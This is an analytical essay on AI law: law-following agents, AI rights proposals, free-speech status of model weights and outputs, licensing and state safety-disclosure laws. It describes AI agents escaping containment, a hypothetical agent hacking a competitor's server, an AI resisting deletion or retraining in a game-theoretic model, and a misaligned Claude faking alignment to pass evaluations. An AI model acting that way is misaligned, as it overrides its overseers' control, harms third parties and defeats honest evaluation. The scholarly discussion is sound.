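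The strongest reason to keep compute as the first stage is that a developer can estimate it before training begins, but can test capabilities only once there is a model. According to LawAI, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Britain's AI Security Institute all disclosed serious failures to contain AI agents in the summer of 2026, including the escape that led to the Hugging Face break-in. A law that applied only after a test had found a dangerous ability would have applied too late to require OpenAI to secure the test environment.

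## Legal duties and rights for AI agents

Liability, insurance and safety reporting put legal duties on the companies that build AI models. LawAI's Legal Frontiers team works on the more unusual idea of putting duties on AI agents themselves. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) set out this idea in *Law-Following AI*, published in the Fordham Law Review. They consider future agents that can do anything a human expert can do at a computer, and could therefore commit many of the same crimes. They want the law to require developers, at least where the stakes are high, to design such agents to refuse illegal orders.

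### Henchmen and law-following agents

O'Keefe and colleagues compare two kinds of loyal agent. An "AI henchman" breaks the law whenever that benefits its user, while a law-following agent serves its user only within the law. A henchman would still obey most laws, just as a drug smuggler keeps to the speed limit to avoid being stopped. Suppose that breaking into a rival's server is worth $1 million to the user, the penalty is $10 million and the chance of getting caught is 5 percent. The expected penalty is only $500,000, so the henchman breaks in. A law-following agent would refuse even if there were no chance of getting caught.

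AI henchmen could also be more effective criminals than people. They would not testify in exchange for a shorter sentence, their users could erase their memory, and they might hide a crime even from the user, who could then plausibly deny knowing about it. Some customers would want such agents, so market forces alone won't stop developers from selling them.

The law already expects human representatives to put legality first. An employee has no duty to carry out an unlawful order and can't use the order as a defense against liability. States grant corporate charters only for lawful purposes, and courts can dissolve a corporation that keeps breaking the law.

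The argument is most persuasive for agents that work for a government. Someone who wants to seize power illegally needs soldiers, police officers and officials to go along, and some of them may refuse. If AI henchmen did those jobs, this obstacle would mostly disappear.

Smaller abuses could also become harder to remedy. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a prisoner who needs daily medicine to keep their eyesight. After the prisoner insults a guard, the warden forges a doctor's note that stops the treatment. The prisoner can sue a human warden for violating the Constitution, and the state will usually pay the damages on the warden's behalf. If an AI agent runs the prison and does the same thing, the prisoner can't sue it, because the federal statute allows suits only against a "person," which the agent is not. Since the agent owes nothing, the state has nothing to pay on its behalf. The medical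 staff believed the note, and in states that are themselves immune, the prisoner can't recover damages from anyone.

Banning AI agents from government would also prevent this, but O'Keefe and colleagues are skeptical of a ban because agents could improve public services, foreign governments will use them, and officials may need trusted AI systems to supervise untrusted ones. They would instead require anyone deploying an agent in a sensitive post to show beforehand that it follows the law. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan 2025), a shorter piece for Lawfare, calls for the same requirement.

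### Duties without personhood

A legal person has both rights and duties, though some beings, such as young children, have rights but few duties. O'Keefe and colleagues propose treating AI agents as "legal actors" that have duties but not necessarily any rights. They reason that if a knife could perceive that someone was about to use it for murder, and could retract its blade, it would be reasonable to require it to do so.

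*The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) cites a precedent in Spanish law, which recognizes certain entities without legal personality. Slavery, under which people had legal duties and no rights, is a much worse precedent, and O'Keefe and colleagues reject it as a model. They leave open whether AI systems might one day deserve protection, and suspect that people will feel pressure to grant them rights once agents matter to the economy.

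Many legal duties also depend on what somebody knew or intended, and philosophers disagree about whether an AI system can know or intend anything. O'Keefe and colleagues think courts could apply such duties without settling that question. A court might presume that an agent knows whatever its instructions contained, or it might read the reasoning the agent wrote out before acting, though this doesn't always reflect how a model reached its decision. Legislators could also write a separate code for agents that doesn't refer to mental states. An agent would violate it by causing harm that a reasonable person with the same information would have expected.

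### An agent told to get a competitor's files

The fictive approach is a milder alternative in which the agent has no duties of its own. A court or developer instead asks what law a human would have broken by doing the same thing. Legislators already use this comparison, as in the Rhode Island liability bill. Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) note in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act similarly refer to model behavior that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.

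Suppose a sales manager tells an AI agent to get a competitor's price files by Friday. The agent finds a leaked password, logs in to the competitor's server and copies the files. The manager never mentioned hacking and doesn't ask how the agent got them. A human who did this would have committed a federal crime, because US law forbids intentionally accessing a computer without authorization.

Under ordinary liability, the competitor has to find a human at fault. That would be easy if the manager had ordered the break-in. Since the manager didn't, the competitor probably has to prove that the company was careless in choosing or supervising the agent. The competitor can't easily use respondeat superior, the rule that an employer pays for the wrongs its employees commit at work, because that rule applies only if the employee has committed a wrong, and legally the agent hasn't.

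Under the fictive approach, the court finds that a human would have broken the hacking law, and a statute can then make the company or the developer pay. This works only if the legislature has passed such a statute and the statute specifies who pays and for which wrongs.

If the agent has actual legal duties, it has itself broken the law, and a court could hold the company responsible much as it would for a human employee. The company would also have been required to use an agent designed not to use the password. Such an agent would look for published prices instead, or tell the manager that it can't get the files legally.

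O'Keefe and colleagues' main argument for actual duties is that a company or government shouldn't be able to escape legal obligations by replacing a person with a machine. Actual duties would prevent this across many areas of law at once, while a legislature using the fictive approach might miss some. This is a good reason but perhaps not a decisive one, because a single statute could make whoever uses an agent liable for its acts as if a human employee had committed them. The competitor would then get the same money, and so would the prisoner if the state also gave up its immunity. Under either approach, developers can train an agent to refuse forbidden conduct, since they only need a description of it. The requirement to build agents that refuse probably matters more than who formally holds the duty.

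### Legal alignment

In a January 2026 survey, Kolt and colleagues place law-following AI within a wider field they call legal alignment. AI alignment is the work of deciding how AI systems should behave and getting them to behave that way. The survey describes three uses of law in this work. Developers can use the content of legal rules as their standard, so that an agent selling a product makes no fraudulent claims. They can borrow lawyers' methods of interpretation, for example to help a model apply an ambiguous principle in the written "constitution" that Anthropic uses to train Claude. They can also use legal concepts as a blueprint for addressing problems of trust and cooperation, since lawyers have long dealt with people who delegate tasks to others.

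The 17 authors include lawyers and computer scientists from Stanford, MIT, Harvard, Princeton, Johns Hopkins and Oxford, as well as Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Only O'Keefe lists a post at LawAI. The idea has therefore spread well beyond the organization that promoted it, although Open Philanthropy has funded Kolt's laboratory.

Part of the appeal is legitimacy, since AI companies now mostly write the rules that their models follow. In 2024, after Google tried to make Gemini's pictures of people more diverse, the model produced racially diverse German soldiers from 1943. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that laws passed by elected legislatures are a more legitimate way to settle contested values than decisions by a company's employees, and that courts can resolve disputes about what the laws mean. Kolt and colleagues call legal alignment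 only a "lower bound," which leaves room for further ethical limits.

Far less is known about how well models follow the law. Kolt and colleagues list tests of legal compliance in realistic settings among the work still to do. O'Keefe and colleagues cite OpenAI's results on a related question, whether GPT-4.5, an early 2025 model, refused requests that broke OpenAI's rules and complied with those that didn't. It refused 85 to 99 percent of the forbidden requests, depending on the test, and complied with 71 to 85 percent of the acceptable ones. These results are weak evidence of whether an agent would break a law halfway through a long and apparently innocent task, as in the example of the price files.

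### Rights as a reason to cooperate

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), Salib and Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, ask what the law should do if developers fail to align their agents. They consider an AI system about as capable as people, with goals that partly conflict with its owner's. The owner may lawfully delete or retrain the system, and has good reason to, because a better-aligned replacement would be worth more. A system that can reason strategically would expect this and might act first to prevent it.

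Salib and Goldstein model humans and AI as players in a game in which each side can attack or ignore the other. A human "attack" includes switching the AI off. Each cell gives the AI's payoff first.

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore the AI |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **AI ignores humans** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

The numbers are only illustrative. If humans attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking too and nothing by not attacking. If humans leave it alone, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by not attacking. The AI does better by attacking in either case, and so do the humans. Both therefore end up with 1,000 when they could have had 3,000, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma.

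Threatening the AI with legal penalties doesn't help, because a system that already expects deletion has little more to lose. A right not to be deleted might help. In one version of the model, this right gives an AI that obeys its owner 1,500 and leaves humans 3,500. The AI then prefers obeying to war, which is worth 1,000 to it, and humans prefer exploiting the AI to leaving it alone, which is worth 3,000 to them. This result depends on the exact numbers. If a successful attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, humans could not give the AI more than 1,000 and still keep 3,000. Humans would also be tempted to withdraw the right later, since it reduces their payoff.

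Salib and Goldstein therefore propose giving AI agents the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for torts, which corporations already have. A contract between humans and AI not to destroy each other would be worthless, because after a breach there might be no court left to enforce it. But courts can enforce small contracts, such as one that trades computing time for a vaccine design. In their model, each such trade is worth 3 to each side, so after 1,667 trades each side has gained 5,001, more than it could have gained by attacking.

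Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting and write that including it would in general only mean that more trades were needed. But if the discount rate is constant and high enough, no number of trades makes up for it. If each trade counts for 0.1 percent less than the one before, even an endless series is worth only about 3,000, which is less than attacking is worth. For trading to be worth more, the rate has to be below 0.06 percent per trade, unless the trades become more valuable over time. A small chance at every step that trade will break down has the same effect as discounting.

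Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that even when trade is valuable, both sides attacking remains a stable outcome, because a side that expects an attack does better by attacking. If the whole series of trades is worth 6,000, trading is the better choice only for a side that thinks the other is more likely than not to trade. If the series is worth 5,001, that side has to be about 99.9 percent sure. Salib and Goldstein suggest that granting the rights would itself help, by showing the AI that humans intend to cooperate.

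The other main doubt is whether people will have anything to sell. Salib and Goldstein answer with comparative advantage. A lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour could do her own taxes in half an hour, but this would cost her $500 of paid work, so she hires a slower accountant for $300. Similarly, an AI system short of computer chips might pay people to maintain its servers even if it could do the job better. But if the system is short of energy, which people also need, it might gain more by taking their supply. Salib and Goldstein concede that their argument fails in that case, and that it would also fail for an AI powerful enough to win a war while losing almost nothing.

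Owning property would also let an AI system buy weapons or influence. Salib and Goldstein would make the rights conditional on not using wealth this way, and would deny AI systems any right to copy or improve themselves or to keep their activities private. Those limits are sensible, but enforcing them requires considerable control over systems that the proposal assumes their owners can't fully control. As evidence that trade brings peace, they cite Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims historically traded and which have less religious conflict today. That is encouraging for people, but it may not apply to AI systems, which could copy themselves quickly.

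Their point about penalties doesn't refute law-following AI, because O'Keefe and colleagues rely mainly on the agent's design rather than the threat of punishment. The two camps also overlap, since Salib co-wrote the Institute for Law & AI's 2026 report on its law-following AI workshop.

### Which laws, and who decides

An agent might have a user in Germany, a server in Ireland and a customer in Texas. Kolt and colleagues list several possible ways to choose which law governs, such as by the location of the user or the server, but it's unclear who should choose. O'Keefe and colleagues would start by requiring agents to follow core criminal, constitutional and tort law, and might let an agent take some risk when the law is uncertain. O'Keefe had already limited the duty to a defined set of laws in *Law-Following AI 1* (2022). A commenter on that piece objected that an AI system that follows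 human preferences would obey any obviously good law anyway. That may be true if the user means well, but not if the user wants the AI to break the law.

If AI systems could own property and make contracts, courts would need a way to tell one system from another. When a model runs as a thousand copies, a court would have to decide which copy signed a contract and which owns the payment. Salib and Goldstein leave open how to do this.

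Unjust laws are a harder problem for law-following AI. In 1850 Congress commanded citizens to help capture people who had escaped from slavery, and many refused. An agent designed only to refuse illegal acts could refuse too, if the law let it decline the task. But where the law compels the act, refusing is illegal, so treating the law as a minimum standard doesn't help. Law-following agents would obstruct a coup, but they might serve a government that had changed the law to permit oppression. Requiring agents to obey legal prohibitions, but not most legal commands, would reduce this danger.

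The agent also has to judge, when it acts, whether an order is legal. Human officials disagree about doubtful orders, so some may resist an unlawful one. Thousands of copies of one model would probably all reach the same answer, right or wrong, and whoever trained the model would have influenced that answer in advance. The test before deployment is supposed to catch mistakes, but it would be least reliable if the executive branch tested its own agents, since the risk of abuse is greatest there. A body that answers to Congress or the courts would be a better choice to run the test.

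### Whether training can deliver it

O'Keefe and colleagues accept that current training methods give no strong guarantee that an advanced agent will follow the law. Testing may not provide one either, since Kolt and colleagues report that AI systems can recognize safety tests and sometimes conceal their misalignment. In one experiment that Salib and Goldstein describe, Anthropic deliberately built a misaligned version of Claude, which reasoned that it should pretend to be aligned until it had passed its evaluations. The experiment shows that such behavior is possible, but not that it is common. An agent that only pretended to follow the law would be much like the one in Salib and Goldstein's game, and would obey only while doing so served its goals.

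Imperfect training would still make large crimes harder, especially those that need many agents to cooperate, but it would do less to stop a persistent user. If an agent refuses an illegal order 95 percent of the time, and each attempt is independent, someone who asks 50 times has a 92 percent chance of getting it to comply at least once. A prison or an army would therefore need to record refusals and stop people from asking again.

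## Whether model weights and AI outputs are protected speech

O'Keefe and colleagues want governments to test AI agents before putting them in sensitive posts. That raises few free speech problems, because a government can set conditions for the software it uses. Requiring every developer to get a license before releasing a model is much riskier legally. The First Amendment to the US Constitution forbids laws "abridging the freedom of speech," and a chatbot's output is mostly words and pictures. If a court treated that output or the model's weights as protected speech, the licensing agency would resemble a censor who reviews books before anyone may print them.

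### The constitutional tests

A court first decides whether a law restricts speech. If it does, the court asks whether the law is content-based, meaning that it applies because of what somebody says. As an example of a content-based law, Mark and Scher describe a state ban on pictures of cannabis in public service announcements. A ban on all televised announcements after 10 p.m. would be content-neutral.

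Content-based laws normally have to pass strict scrutiny, which means the government must have a compelling interest and restrict no more speech than necessary. Few such laws survive, according to *AI Speech Is Protected but Not Immune from Liability*, an article from AEI, a conservative think tank. Content-neutral laws get intermediate scrutiny, which requires an important interest, a reasonable fit between the law and that interest, and other ways for people to communicate. A few kinds of speech, such as incitement and true threats, get no protection.

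A prior restraint stops speech before the public receives it. Courts distrust prior restraints even more than punishment after the fact, because people can't judge what a censor has suppressed.

### Source code and the encryption cases

In the 1990s the US government treated encryption software as a weapon and required a license to export it. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle. The State Department refused to let him share either the source code or his paper describing it, so he sued. In 1999 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for him. It reasoned that cryptographers use source code to explain ideas to one another, much as mathematicians use equations, and that the license requirement was therefore an unlawful prior restraint on speech.

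The Ninth Circuit then withdrew its opinion to rehear the case, and the government changed its rules before the rehearing. *Bernstein* therefore binds no court, though many have cited it. Two appeals courts later gave code weaker protection, holding that it can be speech but that the government can still regulate its function. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that source code is speech but chose intermediate scrutiny, because the export rules were aimed at what encryption code does. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit upheld an order against distributing a program that unlocked DVDs, for much the same reason.

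### Numbers that nobody can read

Weights are less like ordinary writing than source code is. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that weights mainly serve as instructions to a machine. Programmers can read source code, but nobody can tell what billions of weights mean by looking at them. Researchers can learn something by studying weights, but people can learn by studying anything. Rozenshtein borrows law professor Orin Kerr's example of a padlock, which isn't speech even though handing it to someone may be the best way to explain how it works.

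He allows two exceptions. A ban on sharing weights might violate users' rights if it stopped them from using a model at all, although most people use models over the internet and never handle the weights. The First Amendment would apply if somebody published weights to protest AI regulation, but the government could still win if it had an important reason unrelated to the protest and restricted no more than necessary.

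The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a civil liberties group, disagreed in comments to the Commerce Department. CDT (2024) conceded that people can't read weights directly, but argued that weights are more expressive than encryption code because they reflect patterns in a vast amount of human language and users can generate all kinds of text and images with them. This is a better reason to think weights are valuable than to think they are speech. A piano can produce any amount of music, and a ban on pianos would burden musicians, but that doesn't make a piano speech.

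*Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment* (Paradis 2024) makes a stronger argument, based on editing. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court said that social media companies engage in expression when they select and arrange other people's posts, even if they use algorithms to do it. Paradis, a lawyer who also teaches at Columbia, reasons that developers likewise select the texts that go into a language model. A model trained only on Fox News transcripts would give very different answers from one trained only on MSNBC transcripts. Paradis answers the objection that people can't read model weights by comparing them to the marks on a compact disc, which people can't read either.

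A disc is a poor comparison for model weights, because a player reproduces a recording that somebody made, whereas a model generates new text for each prompt. The point about selecting training data is harder to answer, since a law that told developers to leave out certain newspapers would plainly regulate opinion. But a law against releasing models that can help design a pathogen would apply regardless of which newspapers the developers chose. Even a court that considered weights expressive could follow *Junger* and *Corley* and apply intermediate scrutiny to that law. Paradis would accept intermediate scrutiny for the algorithms that run a model but not for the weights, which he regards as data that encode speech.

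### Whose speech is a chatbot's answer?

AI outputs look much more like speech than model weights do, since people can read them, but it is hard to say who is speaking. In *Freedom of Speech and AI Output*, Lemley, Henderson and Volokh (2023) are inclined to protect outputs anyway. An AI program has no constitutional rights, but its creators do. More importantly, they argue, users have a right to listen to what the program produces and to speak with its help.

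Volokh developed the point about creators in a 2024 article for Lawfare. A newspaper publisher sets an editorial direction by hiring reporters and establishing procedures, and an AI company does the same by choosing training data and adjusting the model. He concludes that the AI company has a claim to the same rights as the publisher. Exceptions such as defamation would still apply.

Salib (2024) argues in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* that AI outputs are no one's protected speech. Developers build chatbots that can produce almost any statement, including ones the developers have never thought about or would deny, so, in his view, the answers are no more the developers' speech than a child's remarks are the parents' speech. Users usually want something they haven't thought of themselves, so the answers aren't their speech either. AI systems have no constitutional rights. A corporation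 has speech rights only because its people do, so it has none in words that none of them spoke.

Salib would still give outputs some protection. People have an interest in listening even to speakers without First Amendment rights, such as foreigners abroad, and they can use a chatbot as a tool for their own speech, as they might use a loudspeaker. Courts apply less strict review to laws that burden listening or tools. He thinks effective safety laws must block dangerous outputs well before they cause a catastrophe, and that strict scrutiny would lead legislators to narrow those laws until they did much less good. That concern makes the question important but has no bearing on whether outputs are speech.

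His theory also implies that courts should apply a lenient test to a state law barring chatbots from criticizing the governor. Even a judge who agreed that nobody was speaking would probably not want to do that.

*AI + 1A* (Barthold, 2026) concentrates on this danger. Barthold, who works for the technology policy group TechFreedom, doesn't mention Salib but answers the same argument. He asks conservatives and liberals to imagine their opponents deciding what chatbots may say. Like Volokh, he treats the choice of training data and safety rules as editing, but he relies first on the rights of listeners. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a federal law that let the Post Office hold back communist propaganda from abroad unless the addressee returned a card asking for it. The Court ruled that the law burdened the addressee's rights, and Barthold infers that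 the source of a text doesn't matter.

*Lamont* is a good precedent for him, since the publisher was in China. But the Court gave listeners less protection in *Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972), where it accepted that American academics had a right to receive a Belgian Marxist's ideas but let the government keep him out of the country. That is closer to the weaker protection Salib has in mind, although the government has unusually broad power over immigration.

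Full protection for outputs would also affect Weil's liability plan. CDT considers liability after release more likely to be constitutional than licensing before it, which favors Weil's approach. But Barthold also cites *Smith v. California* (1959), in which the Court refused to let Los Angeles hold a bookseller strictly liable for an obscene book, because booksellers would then stock far fewer books. An AI developer could make the same argument against strict liability for a chatbot's answers.

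Barthold writes mainly about opinions, companionship and professional advice, and he dismisses the idea of a superhuman AI that wants to harm people as too speculative to use. The two sides may disagree less about weapons than their titles suggest. Paradis notes that appeals courts have given governments considerable latitude to punish spreading instructions for making drugs, evading taxes or committing murder for hire. A narrow ban on instructions for making a pathogen might therefore survive even if outputs are speech. Salib's theory would matter more for a broad rule, such as one that kept models from explaining large parts of virology because a terrorist could use some of it.

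Atkinson, Hwang and Morrison (2025), in *Intentionally Unintentional*, go further than Salib. They argue that a model has no intention to communicate, so its outputs generally aren't speech and users have little or no right to receive them. In support, they quote a 1983 decision in which an appeals court declined to consider the free speech rights of Blackie, a talking cat. Blackie's owners, however, were not asking the court to protect an audience like AI users, who may rely on a model for news and medical advice.

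*A Free Speech Dilemma* (Mwafulirwa, 2026) proposes that courts look for a human link case by case, using factors such as how much of the training data people wrote and whether users' prompts shape the results. Current chatbots would pass this test. But as developers train more on the outputs of other models, two chatbots might give the same answer and only one chatbot's answer might be protected.

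### The Character.AI ruling

Judge Anne Conway was one of the first to consider whether AI output is protected speech, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother's suit over her son's suicide. In 2025 she refused to dismiss the case on First Amendment grounds, writing that she was "not prepared to hold" that a language model's output is speech. But Branum (2026), in *If AI Outputs Aren’t Speech, Who Has to Prove They’re Human?*, points out that Conway also let the company invoke its users' right to receive the output. She left the question open, finding only that the company hadn't yet explained why the words were speech.

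Conway relied partly on Justice Amy Coney Barrett's concurring opinion in *Moody*, in which she asked whether anyone makes an expressive choice when a company lets a language model decide which posts are hateful enough to remove. Columbia Journalism Review attributes a related theory to two Stanford law graduates, who argue that words are speech only if the speaker knows what he is saying.

Barthold objects that the law protects plenty of expression that nobody fully controls. The painter Jackson Pollock didn't know exactly where his paint would land. In *Hurley* (1995), the Supreme Court protected the organizers of a Boston parade, although they let in almost every group and didn't edit anyone's message. These examples show that a speaker doesn't have to choose every word to be protected. But Pollock and the parade organizers were each making a particular work, which is less obviously true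 of a company with a general-purpose chatbot.

The parties settled in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed Conway's ruling. It doesn't bind other judges, and other chatbot suits continue. Barthold reports that the Ninth Circuit and a North Carolina court also relied on Barrett's questions in social media cases in 2025.

Branum, who works at CDT, has a practical objection to any test that depends on human authorship. Suppose a state requires labels on machine-written election messages. A campaign volunteer tells an AI agent to promote a candidate, and weeks later the agent is still writing its own posts. Nobody can tell from the words alone whether a person wrote them. Websites might respond by making everyone prove they are human before posting, which would end much anonymous speech and still wouldn't establish who wrote each post. Branum accepts that this problem need not arise when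 a law regulates a known chatbot company. Her objection therefore has little force against a licensing requirement for frontier models.

### Who holds which view

Salib was an adviser to the Center for AI Safety when he published his article, and he thanks the center for its support. Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies how governments could halt dangerous AI development, and Mark was a fellow at the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative, another AI safety group. Rozenshtein helped write the research agenda that followed the Center for AI Safety's workshop, but he is now affiliated with a university, Lawfare and two general policy institutions. The main defenders of strong protection were at universities, a law firm, a civil liberties group and a technology think tank when they wrote.

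This division has exceptions. Atkinson and colleagues, who deny protection more broadly than Salib does, work at the University of Texas and the Allen Institute for AI. Mark and Scher expect courts to protect text that people produce with AI, and they advise lawmakers to assume a high level of protection. But like Salib, they conclude that effective regulation is possible. There are too few authors to separate the influence of funding from that of the views that led them to safety organizations.

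Mark and Scher's paper is the most useful of these for a legislator because it applies the doctrine to two specific proposals. It still warrants some caution. Mark did most of the work, and in MIRI's announcement, *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, Mark (2025) describes the paper as a starting point on a subject outside the supervising team's expertise.

### A license before release

Suppose Congress requires a license from an agency before anyone releases a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, whether by publishing its weights or by selling access online. The agency tests a new model, finds that it can help a beginner make a pathogen, and refuses the license, so the developer sues.

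The court would first ask whether the license restricts speech. Mark and Scher think the training algorithms that engineers write and discuss are probably speech, and so are outputs that people use to express themselves. They think weights probably aren't, because weights resemble object code, the machine-readable form of a program. They say the Ninth Circuit declined to protect object code in *Bernstein*, but Rozenshtein more accurately says the court expressly left that question open. CDT reads *Corley* as holding that object code can be expressive. If the court reviewing the license found no speech, the First Amendment challenge would fail.

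If the court did find that the license restricted speech, it would treat the license as an administrative prior restraint, which is easier to defend than an outright ban. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court allowed such systems only with procedural safeguards. Under the case law that Mark and Scher summarize, the agency must have clear standards and decide promptly, the applicant must be able to go to court, and the government must justify a refusal.

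Mark and Scher are confident that a licensing law could include these safeguards, but the burden of proof may cause more trouble than they expect. They model their license on drug and aircraft approval, where the company has to show that its product is safe. Under *Freedman*, the agency would have to show that the model is dangerous. It could do so in this example, because its test found a dangerous ability, but it might not be able to refuse a license because the developer couldn't prove that the model had no such ability. Speed is also a difficulty, since a censor can watch a film in two hours, whereas thorough tests of a frontier model could take months.

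Next, the court would decide whether the agency's test is content-based. If the agency had tested whether the model tries to escape from a closed environment, the court could say that the law regulates conduct. Intermediate scrutiny would then apply, and most of the special safeguards would no longer apply. The Supreme Court has accepted highway safety and energy conservation as important interests, so preventing an AI catastrophe should qualify. But a test for help with pathogens examines the content of the model's text, so a court could easily call it content-based and apply strict scrutiny.

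The government would then need a compelling interest, for which Mark and Scher rely on *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010). A human rights group wanted to teach peaceful conflict resolution to two organizations that the government had listed as terrorist. The Supreme Court let the government forbid this without proof that either organization was about to attack the United States. Mark and Scher infer that courts can act on dangers that have not yet materialized, and that courts will find the danger of AI-assisted biological weapons more persuasive than that of loss of control. *Holder* helps them less than they suggest, because the Court stressed that the ban covered only work coordinated with foreign terrorist groups, whereas a developer who publishes weights offers them to everyone.

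Finally, the law would have to be narrowly tailored. CDT warned in 2024 that courts would be skeptical of rules based on the number of operations used to train a model, because that number doesn't clearly correspond to any specific risk. The government could best answer that the threshold is only a first filter, as LawAI recommends, and that the agency refuses a license only if a model fails its tests. The government's case would also be stronger if the agency let the developer sell filtered access online while keeping the weights private, since a court will look for less restrictive ways to prevent the harm.

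Mark and Scher expect courts to permit licensing. Their forecast is reasonable for a law aimed at preventing escape or hacking, but courts could uphold or strike down one aimed at preventing dangerous explanations.

### Classified AI research

Their other proposal would let the government classify AI research, including work by private scientists. It is modeled on the Atomic Energy Act, under which some nuclear information is secret from the moment somebody produces it. Suppose a professor discovers a way to train frontier models with a tenth of the usual compute. The government classifies the method, but she plans to publish it anyway.

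A court would have little doubt that a researcher's paper is speech. Research inside a company might get somewhat less protection. Mark and Scher argue that a secrecy label alone wouldn't be a prior restraint, but a court order stopping publication at officials' request would be a classic one.

In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the government asked the courts to stop newspapers from printing a secret history of the Vietnam War, and the Supreme Court refused. Mark and Scher take their test from that case. To block publication, the government must show that it will surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the nation or its people. The phrase comes from Justice Potter Stewart's concurring opinion, not the Court's opinion, but it is a fair guide to how much the government has to prove.

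In *United States v. Progressive* (1979), a federal judge stopped a magazine from printing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after another newspaper published similar information, so no higher court decided whether the judge was right. The judge also had solid evidence of what a hydrogen bomb does, whereas Mark and Scher wrote in September 2025 that AI had not yet demonstrated comparable destruction. The break-in at Hugging Face the following July gives the government a better example, but it would still have to connect the danger to the professor's paper. Somebody would have to spend a great deal of money to train a model with her method, and the model would then have to cause a disaster. That damage is neither direct nor immediate, so the government would probably lose.

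The government could instead prosecute her after publication, which would avoid a prior restraint. By then the method would be public, and a trial might force it to disclose even more.

Scientists can also choose to keep their work secret, which the First Amendment doesn't prevent. In 1940, American physicists withheld a measurement showing that graphite would work well in a nuclear reactor. German scientists got the same measurement wrong and turned to heavy water, which they could never get enough of. AI companies already have commercial reasons to keep their best methods secret, but a professor whose career depends on publishing has much less reason to do so.

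## Whether developers can be made to publish safety information

The state laws now in place for frontier models require developers to publish safety information, but let them release models without a license. Requiring a developer to publish still regulates speech, because the First Amendment protects the choice to stay silent. If courts strike down these requirements, Winter and Bullock's plan to prepare now and regulate later would lose much of the information it depends on.

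### The three state laws

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required each large frontier developer to publish and follow a framework explaining how it decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe, how it reduces that risk, how it protects unreleased weights from theft and how it uses outside evaluators. When it releases a new frontier model, it must also publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results. The statute defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also happen in one of a few listed ways, such as through help with a biological weapon or a model escaping its developer's control.

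Some information goes only to the state. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to California's emergency office, and large developers regularly send it summaries of the risks from models they use internally. A violation can cost a large developer up to $1 million.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties but gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect the same month and adds independent audits from January 2028. All three laws largely leave each company to decide how safe a model has to be.

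### Two easier tests

When a law requires a company to say something, a court starts from strict scrutiny because the law dictates the content of speech. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026), a LawAI commentary, describes two tests for commercial speech that are easier for a law to pass. The Supreme Court usually defines commercial speech as speech that does no more than propose a transaction, such as an advertisement, but courts disagree about how much further the category extends.

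In *Central Hudson* (1980), the Supreme Court struck down New York's ban on electric utilities advertising to promote the use of electricity. The Court set out a form of intermediate scrutiny, under which the government needs a substantial interest and its rule must advance that interest directly without being more extensive than necessary.

*Zauderer* (1985) concerned an Ohio lawyer who advertised that clients would owe no legal fees if they lost, but didn't mention that they might owe court costs. The Court held that Ohio could make him mention the costs. Under *Zauderer*, a state can require a disclosure that is purely factual and uncontroversial if it is reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unjustified or unduly burdensome.

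Suppose a state makes AI companies publish a list of all their security breaches. Under *Zauderer*, the state mostly has to show that the list is factual, relates to protecting customers and isn't too hard to compile. Under *Central Hudson*, a judge can also ask whether a yearly total would have been enough. Most disclosure laws survive *Zauderer*, so companies that challenge them try hard to keep courts from applying it.

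### How the easier test narrowed

*NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018) helped those companies. California had required crisis pregnancy centers, which try to dissuade women from having abortions, to post notices about their services and the state's. The Supreme Court refused to apply *Zauderer*, partly because abortion is a controversial topic. Companies could now argue that a statement was controversial even if it was entirely true.

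The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, at first read *NIFLA* narrowly. In 2019 it upheld a Berkeley ordinance that made shops warn customers that a phone carried in a pocket might exceed federal radiation guidelines. Scientists disagreed about the danger, but the court saw no heated political controversy. Later panels treated scientific disagreement as enough to make a warning controversial, and blocked cancer warnings for acrylamide, a chemical in some cooked foods, and for the weedkiller glyphosate. These rulings make laws like SB 53 harder to defend, because experts disagree about AI catastrophe at least as much as they do about glyphosate.

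Two rulings in 2024 went further and held that certain reports weren't commercial speech. One involved a California law requiring social media companies to report how they moderate hate speech, misinformation and other categories chosen by the state. The panel suggested that California could require companies to publish their existing moderation policies, but not to address politically fraught topics on the state's terms. The other involved a law requiring online businesses to assess the risk that their products expose children to harmful content, and to describe how they would reduce it. The court applied strict scrutiny because the businesses had to give opinions about what is harmful. Those reports would have gone to the attorney general on request, not to the public, so keeping a safety report confidential doesn't by itself avoid the constitutional problem.

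In 2025, however, the Ninth Circuit upheld an Oregon requirement that drug manufacturers explain how they arrived at their prices. The court classed these explanations as commercial speech, because they give economic information about particular products on the market, and applied intermediate scrutiny. The manufacturers asked the Supreme Court to take the case, and Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, filed a brief supporting them.

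### xAI's challenge to AB 2013

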